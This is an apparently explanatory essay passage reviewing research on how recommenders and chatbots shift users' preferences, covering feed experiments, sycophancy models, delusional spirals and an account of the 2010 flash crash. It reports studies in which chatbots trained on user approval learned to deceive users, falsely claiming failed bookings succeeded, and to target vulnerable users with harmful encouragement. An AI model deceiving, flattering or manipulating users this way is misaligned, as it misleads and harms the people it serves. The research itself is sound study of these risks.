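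A recommender can change users' preferences without any plan to do so if people come to like what they see. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents each user and each item as an arrow of length 1. The user's rating of an item ranges from −1, when the two arrows point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. After each item, the user's arrow turns towards the item's arrow if they liked it and away if they didn't, by an amount that grows with the strength of the reaction. If a recommender repeats one item, the quantity 1/rating² − 1 is divided by (1 + η)² each time, where η is how easily the user is swayed. With η at 0.1, a rating that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.70 after 24 showings and 0.996 after 50.

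Maximising ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model. The recommender only has to find one item the user likes slightly and keep showing it, and the ratings will eventually be very high, whichever item it picked. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that keeping preferences where they started is the more interesting goal. Their algorithm does this approximately, if the catalogue is varied enough, by mixing items whose effects on the user's preferences cancel out.

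### Predicting the shift and penalising it

Before releasing a recommender, a company would need to know how it will shift users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict this from ordinary records of what people saw and chose. These records don't show what people wanted, so the method assumes a rule linking preferences to choices, under which people are more likely to pick items they would enjoy more. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. The rule converts this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices.

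To test a new recommender, the researchers have it offer items to the modelled user, and they draw a choice from the prediction. They then add the items and the choice to the history and repeat the process. This forecasts how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

The forecast doesn't show whether a shift is bad, and Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad shift directly. They list some "safe shifts" and flag whatever strays far from them. Their first baseline is the user's initial preferences. They call this baseline very crude, since people change anyway. The second is "natural" change, which would ideally mean how tastes develop in someone who has access to everything and full control over the process. They approximate it with a recommender that picks at random.

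The penalised objective adds two figures to ordinary engagement, with equal weight. The figure for each baseline measures how much someone with those baseline preferences would have enjoyed the items the user chose. A recommender trained on this objective gains much less from items that only a changed user would enjoy.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users' choices were less random near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see next. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's own equations, and it still performed well when given a somewhat wrong rule for how users choose.

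The table gives the results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

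The unpenalised long-run recommender got the most engagement, from items that users would originally have found worthless. It moved nearly all users' preferences to one part of the circle. The next-step recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly, so short-sighted training also changed preferences. With the penalty, the long-run recommender stayed much closer to both baselines, but its engagement was 30% lower than without it. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company might disagree.

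A real company would have to train on the learned model instead of on people. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender still had a much higher sum than the unpenalised one, 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model's estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than double the true figure. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but badly understated how far the unpenalised one had moved people.

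The penalised recommenders achieved high sums partly because they were trained to maximise the sum. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work if preferences behave roughly as assumed. They wrote that no one had yet measured how often real recommenders cause unwanted preference shifts.

### Chatbots trained on approval

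A chatbot's developer can ask users whether they liked an answer and train the model on their replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that this can reward harmful behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

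In two of their four settings, the model won approval by backing what the user already wanted or believed: it encouraged drug use in users who were tempted, and agreed with political views however extreme. The other two come closer to changing the user. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. And when users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because the simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. (The researchers acknowledge that this last setting is unrealistic.)

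In their most striking result, they made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to them while treating the rest properly, a pattern that would hardly show in an average over all conversations. Identifying the vulnerable users was easier than it would be in real life, because their background text included hints that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Mixing in safety training or using another model to filter conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

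Ordinary sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can arise without any such users. Developers commonly train a chatbot in two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher. Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its starting version. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, in the ideal case, the second stage multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

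Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting the user earns 0, training raises agreement to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise agreement to only 2.7%. The increase in percentage points is largest when the starting model is split between agreeing and correcting.

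The extra reward for agreement comes from raters' preferences, but a simple majority doesn't determine it. In the standard reward model, it depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, they prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. The average log-odds is still slightly negative, so the reward model gives correction the higher reward, because the strong preference for correction in one pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

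Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to a set of questions, then used real reward models to score 64 answers to each question that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

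They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, which is 1 in the example above. They haven't tested this, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. They also conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because people prefer answers that confirm their own misconceptions. If so, thumbs up from users are a worse training signal than ratings from other people.

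Feedback can also sort users between systems without changing anyone's mind. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. On 160 political questions that were not in their training data, the paired models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. Some of that is random variation between training runs, but in every run the average difference was in the expected political direction. Gentler training left a gap of only 3% to 4% in the two families tested that way.

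An earlier experiment found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Törnberg and colleagues combined the two effects in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences between the models attracted different audiences, whose feedback drove the models further apart. The models diverged in this way only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback.

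In a single set of training runs on a smaller model, pooling the feedback reduced disagreement from 32% with separate audiences to 4% with a shared one. Nobody has yet tested whether real users would notice the kind of differences this training produces and switch models because of them.

### Whether an incentive amounts to intent

Carroll, Chan and colleagues separate four things people can mean when they say that a recommender which polarises users for clicks is trying to manipulate them. The first is incentive, meaning that influencing people raised the system's score in training. The second is intent. The third is covertness, meaning that people don't know what the system is doing to them, and the fourth is harm. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Definitions of manipulation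 differ on whether it requires the other three.

A system may have an incentive but never act on it because it lacks the data or capacity, and an untrained system could do something manipulative by chance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues therefore reserve *intent* for behaviour that can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about its effect on some objective. One definition they review, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, roughly requires that the system had an alternative and that its action was at least as good as any other according to its own model of the world. Another, by Ashton, requires that the system could have done otherwise, can observe the result, foresaw it and benefits from it. Both are hard to apply to a system whose model of the world, if it has one, is hard to find among millions of numbers.

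A different kind of test depends only on behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans hold that a recommender *exploits* its influence if the same training would produce different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. In the small model, this means replacing the 0.4 with 0. The two-week recommender would then show 2 hours in the first week instead of 3.33, so it exploits its influence. The one-week recommender would show 2 hours either way, so it doesn't exploit its influence, although it also raises the user's appetite.

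The version that won by selection is harder to classify. With no influence, *g* = 1 would have beaten *g* = 1.2 every week and the company would have kept it. The training process as a whole therefore meets the test for exploiting influence, but the winning recommender contains no plan, and it would be odd to say that it intended anything. A definition of intent based only on the system's internals would exclude this case, while one based only on training would count something close to natural selection as intentional. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. Whether the system had intent can still matter in court because, by their account, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

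### Training that ignores the gain from a changed user

A developer can try to exclude the reward an AI system gets by changing its user's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this. The developer first marks part of the world, such as a person's political views, as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately acting on it. The developer then picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part would have developed under it. In training, each action earns the reward it would have brought if the delicate part had developed that way. An action can still earn reward in any other way, but not by changing the delicate part.

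Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long path and earns 1 point. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

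In the small model, the user's appetite is the delicate part. Suppose the company trains the two-week recommender on a score calculated with the week 2 appetite held at 2 hours. Week 2's score then doesn't depend on what the recommender showed in week 1, so the best choice for week 1 returns from 3.33 hours to 2. The actual appetite still rises to 2.8. If the company repeats the procedure each week, starting from the current appetite, the recommender behaves exactly like the original one with *g* = 1.

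The method therefore removes the incentive without necessarily preventing the change. Farquhar and colleagues say it makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, so that influence nobody is aiming for is unlikely to do harm. When they applied the method to the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, interests still drifted, but more slowly and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Experiments alone generally can't reveal the effects the method requires over more than one step, so the developer also needs a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

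Holding preferences fixed at their initial values, one of the easier versions, has its own drawback. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender. A recommender that relies on the person's old preferences will keep showing them very little political content.

A broader objection is that people often want a system to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe software that uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of a student's maths exercises. The software is meant to change what the student believes about maths, and would be useless without an incentive to do so. They use this example to argue against treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but it applies equally to a path-specific objective that counts the student's knowledge as delicate, because that objective would not reward the software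 for teaching.

Farquhar and colleagues can reply that the developer shouldn't mark the student's knowledge as delicate. That works for a maths tutor, where almost everyone agrees on what counts as improvement. A news recommender also changes what people know, but the articles that inform a reader about politics may also shift the reader's political views. The developer would have to reward the first effect and ignore the second, even when both come from the same click.

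## What has been measured in recommenders and assistants

Most of the training experiments above used simulated users, who could change only in the ways the researchers had programmed. Real users have their own reasons for watching a video or believing a chatbot, and it is hard to separate these from the system's influence. A retailer, for example, can count the page views that come from clicks on its recommendations, and such counts have put the share at roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why the true effect is probably smaller. Someone looking for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat, but they might have searched for a hat anyway, and the records can't show whether they would have.

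In a feedback loop, the recommender may also have helped to create the wish for a hat. Researchers usually deal with this by holding one part of the loop fixed and varying another. An article on feedback loops from Tech Policy Press mentions studies in which platforms recommend more partisan videos to bots that watch them, and others in which political advertising slightly changes people's opinions. The bot studies hold the viewer fixed and the advertising studies hold fixed what people see, so neither kind can show how far a viewer and a recommender have changed each other.

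### Bots that replay real people's viewing

The most careful bot study of YouTube is *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 125 people's viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. Most of these histories came from people who watched far-right channels. Such histories made up only about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have contained too few.

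For each person's viewing history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. Apart from chance, which the researchers reduced by repeating the runs, any later difference came from following the recommendations instead of the person's own choices.

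The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the number of far-right videos in their history. Partisanship scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos, and each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty of them would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. The gap was also wider after several far-right videos in a row, which is evidence against the idea that the recommender overreacts to a brief interest.

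In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of any centrist. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed an occasional far-right video after 90 videos. The longer a bot's far-right history, the more slowly its homepage adjusted.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. They limit this conclusion to the period since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and can't rule out that YouTube would have reacted differently at normal speed.

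For questions about responsibility, the study's biggest limitation is that bots have no tastes for recommendations to change. The study defines a person's preference as the difference between what they watched and what the recommender would have led them to watch. But these people had been seeing YouTube's recommendations while the panel recorded them, and probably for years before, so the recommendations may have already influenced the preferences being measured.

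Suppose that, in the small model, the recommender always shows 10% less sensational video than the user wants (*g* = 0.9). A user who wants 2 hours gets 1.8, and the next week's appetite is 1 + 1 + 0.72 = 2.72 hours. The recommender then shows 2.45 hours, and the appetite rises to 3.34. In both weeks, a bot that followed the recommender would see less sensational video than the user would have chosen, so a researcher could correctly report a moderating effect. Yet the user's appetite has risen by two thirds, and it would have stayed at 2 hours if the recommender had shown no sensational video.

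The bot study is therefore good evidence against the popular claim that YouTube typically offers people more extreme videos than they would choose, but it can't show where their choices came from. Other studies with scripted accounts have the same limitation, including *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, which tested whether video popularity could explain the partisan slant of what its bots received.

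### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants saw an opening video and then chose each following one from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have either two or three of the four recommendations take the same side as the video they had just seen. Surveys a week before and immediately afterwards measured each person's opinion on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

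The researchers ran this experiment three times. In a fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos and saw a sequence that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Their opinions hardly changed. In one of the three experiments, conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became more conservative by 0.05. The other effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiments were large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't. The political side of the opening video sometimes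 affected moderates' opinions, so the surveys could detect a change.

Participants spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site, which is an obvious limitation, though Liu and colleagues point out that this is long for the field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many such short exposures have changed people's opinions on entrenched issues. They argue that if YouTube were radicalising people en masse, 23 minutes of slanted videos should have had some visible effect. They accept that months or years of exposure might still change people, and that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group. They had trouble recruiting enough people even for these experiments, and warn that much smaller effects may never be detectable under controlled conditions.

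Their reply is convincing if recommendations work like a series of advertisements, each with a small immediate effect, but weaker if they work through habit. In the small model, a one-week test of a steady 2 hours a week showed only half of the eventual rise in appetite, and a 23-minute test would show almost none. The recommendations in these experiments also depended only on the last video, so the site did not build up a profile of the viewer. Everyone received some slanted recommendations, so the experiments compared more slant with less and had no group without a recommender.

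### Changing the feeds people already use

Browser extensions let researchers run longer experiments on real platforms. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to rearrange feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Affective polarization is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party, not disagreement about policy. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and labelled the post as polarizing if it expressed at least four.

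After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week either pushing these posts far down people's feeds or adding more of them. It did not change the control groups' feeds. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of the long-run trend in these feelings in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero.

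Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but these effects had gone by the final survey. Nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted longer. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said people are more emotionally sensitive at the height of a campaign, so the effect may be smaller at other times.

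Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment, covering Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or use one of five alternative algorithms. One of these promoted posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another added posts from reliable news sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

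This is useful evidence on whether short experiments miss a slow build-up. If small effects kept accumulating, six months should have produced a much larger change than a week did, and it didn't. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways and measured slightly different things. Stray and colleagues think they probably measured the level at which the effect settles, since other research suggests people take about three months to adjust to a platform change.

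But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. People were also still writing posts for the platforms' own algorithms. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform itself made the change, because its users would influence one another and its creators would adapt. The experiment therefore tested the feedback loop between a person and a feed, but not the larger loop that includes everyone who posts.

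### Switching an algorithm on and off

Removing a recommender may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

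Switching on X's algorithmic feed made people use X more and made their opinions on current issues more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. For instance, they were 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the feed off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that these deeper identities may take longer to change than the experiment lasted.

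The small model would have predicted a reversal. If the recommender stops showing sensational video to a user whose appetite has reached 4.17 hours, the appetite falls to 3.08 hours the next week, then to 2.54, and keeps falling towards 2. Part of the reason why this did not happen on X seems to be the accounts people follow. People who were switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never been switched, and those posts would keep arriving with the algorithm off.

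This makes it harder to separate a user's choices from a system's influence. Some of these people freely chose to follow accounts they would not have followed without the algorithm, and an analyst who looked at the data a year later would count those follows as evidence of what they want. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also explains why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm might already have influenced whom people followed before the switch.

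Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had opted out of the algorithmic feed may differ in personality and react more strongly to the same posts. The experiment assigned feeds at random, but people had chosen their original feeds, and three quarters were already on the algorithmic one. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who commented on the study, considers the evidence of an effect credible. He thinks the effect came from amplifying engaging posts rather than from direct persuasion.

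### A model of a delusional spiral

Conversations with a chatbot can change a person much faster. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, both on the chatbot's advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes his case and reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left people confident of outlandish beliefs. Some of these cases have led to lawsuits.

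A collection of cases can't show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues instead ask whether sycophancy alone could produce such a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. It is true, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

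1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, which can be thought of as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
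4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds of whichever side it favours by 60/40, or 1.5. Suppose the user happens to begin by saying that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees. The user is now 60% sure of this and more likely to say it again. Three more agreeing replies raise the figure to 69%, 77% and then 84%. Once replies on that side outnumber replies on the other by twelve, the user is over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. The chatbot only agrees with each message, without aiming to convince the user of anything, but each message depends on the earlier agreement.

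The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. The settings imply a rate below 0.8%, caused by unlucky runs of misleading facts. The rate was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were, because the replies then contain no information about vaccines and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. The researchers cite an estimate that current chatbots are sycophantic 50–70% of the time.

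They also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random. This breaks the loop at one point, because the user's opinion no longer affects the reply. Spirals still occurred, but significantly less often than with a sycophantic chatbot at every level. In the model, then, some of the harm comes from false statements and some from the loop itself.

### Why truthful replies and warnings fall short

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up, but a truthful, sycophantic chatbot can still choose which of the two facts to mention. Each fact has a 60% chance of correctly suggesting that vaccines are safe. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can find a fact to support this unless both facts suggest they are safe, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The user therefore hears misleading evidence 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. If the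 user says that vaccines are safe, the figure is only 16%, since both facts would have to be misleading.

Sycophancy thus helps a user who leans towards the truth and harms one who doesn't. If every reply is sycophantic, the average reply pushes the user further from the truth once their confidence in the false belief passes about 71%. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to bring them to that point. With these settings, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the false belief without hearing any false statements. In the simulations, too, truthfulness reduced the number of spirals, but the rate still rose with sycophancy and was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy levels of 10% and above.

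Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. This user estimates the level of sycophancy and the truth about vaccines together. Spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. They declined as sycophancy rose from 60% upwards, because heavy sycophancy is easy to spot. With an informed user, a truthful sycophantic chatbot caused more spirals than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

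Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to present, even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But someone who starts at 50% confidence, updates by Bayes' rule and has a correct picture of the chatbot will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The high rates occur only in users who reason ideally but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial.

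The researchers answer that small rates matter at this scale. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real people may also do worse than the informed user. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but carried on anyway. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, but others accepted or even welcomed it.

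The model leaves out a lot that could help or harm a real user. Its user has no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, and no emotional attachment to the chatbot. The model shows that sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral under these conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the documented cases happened this way.

### Experiments with people and chatbots

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured how a bias grows as it passes between people and an AI system. Participants briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer about 65% of the time. New participants, who saw the classifier's answer after giving their own, began at about 50%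 and moved to about 56%. Bias didn't grow like this when people interacted only with other people. In a related task, an accurate AI system improved people's judgments.

The new participants hadn't trained the classifier, and it didn't learn from them. The experiment therefore follows a bias as it passes once from people to a system and then to other people. It doesn't show what happens when one person and one assistant keep adapting to each other.

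Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If a company trained the model on users' approval, this preference would in turn make the model more sycophantic.

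The largest experiments on persuasion test chatbots that are set up to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. These results are weak evidence about chatbots that nobody has told to persuade, but they show that a developer's choices can greatly alter how much a chatbot changes users' views.

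Evidence on reliance in everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an automated analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. They included messages that Claude wrote in full and users apparently sent word for word. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others. The researchers measured only the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next or would have done without the assistant.

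Most of these studies observe a single conversation or session. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that slower changes have had too little attention. An assistant that remembers a user may rely more and more on its earlier guesses about them and less on what they have just said. Yao describes an assistant that treats a tired user's repeated refusals to write a report as a request for an easier way to write it. The user may not notice this drift because the assistant seems to understand them better over time. The paper presents no data, but studies of single conversations could not detect the drift it describes.

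### From average effects to a particular user

Suppose a man's political views have hardened over two years on a video site, and he blames its recommender. The company could cite the results from the YouTube bots. If its own system behaved the same way, those results would answer a complaint that it kept offering him more extreme videos than he would have picked, but not a complaint that it had shaped what he picked.

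In an experiment on X, some users of the chronological feed were assigned to the algorithmic feed and others stayed on the chronological one. Afterwards, 25.2% of the first group considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of the second. If these figures were exact, at least a fifth of the people in the first group who held that view would not have held it on the chronological feed, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points. This is evidence that the algorithm changed some people's minds, but the experiment doesn't show which people. The result could also be different if the algorithm were compared with something other than a chronological feed.

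Someone who forms a false belief after weeks with a chatbot has better records, since the transcript contains every message. It may show that the chatbot agreed with them hundreds of times, and the simulations show that this could have been enough to produce the belief. But neither the transcript nor the simulations can show what the same person would have believed after the same weeks with an impartial chatbot. To estimate even the average difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more and less sycophantic assistants for months, at the risk of harming some of them.

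## Trading agents that move the prices they learn from

Regulators, prosecutors and economists still disagree about who caused the crash of 6 May 2010, although exchanges record the time of every order to a fraction of a second. Those records are more detailed than a chatbot's transcript, which shows who wrote what. Traders rarely deal with one another directly. They respond to the price, which their own orders change.

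### How an order becomes data

Price impact is the change in price that a trade causes. Suppose the highest offers to buy a stock are for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 100 at $9.98, with more at $9.97. An agent that sells 300 shares at once uses up the first three offers, receives $9.99 a share on average, and leaves $9.97 as the best price for the next seller.

New buyers may soon restore the price, but other traders may take the sale as a sign of bad news. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which much later work builds on, a dealer sees only the total of all orders. Some orders come from people who know what the asset is worth, and others from people who trade for unrelated reasons. The dealer can't tell them apart, so he cuts the price a little for every share sold. Informed traders trade less than they otherwise would, because large orders would reveal what they know.

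The lower price then enters everyone's data. A rival program that follows trends detects a fall and sells, which pushes the price down further. If the first agent learns from recent prices, it is now training on a fall that it partly caused, like the bank that retrains on borrowers its own model has affected. Some programs even trade in order to produce data. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, describes high-frequency algorithms that submit small orders and observe how the market responds. (Jonathan Hall is a member of the Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that looks for threats to the whole financial system.)

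### Three explanations of the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. It begins with one large sell order. At 2:32 pm an investment company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares. E-mini contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed for its sales to equal 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

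High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very often and hold each position only briefly, bought some of these contracts and soon tried to sell them. Few other buyers were left, so they sold largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster. Because its target was 9% of volume, the program had to sell roughly 90 more contracts for every 1,000 that the high-frequency traders exchanged.

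The exchange that runs the E-mini market disputed this account, saying that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of trading while it was being carried out.

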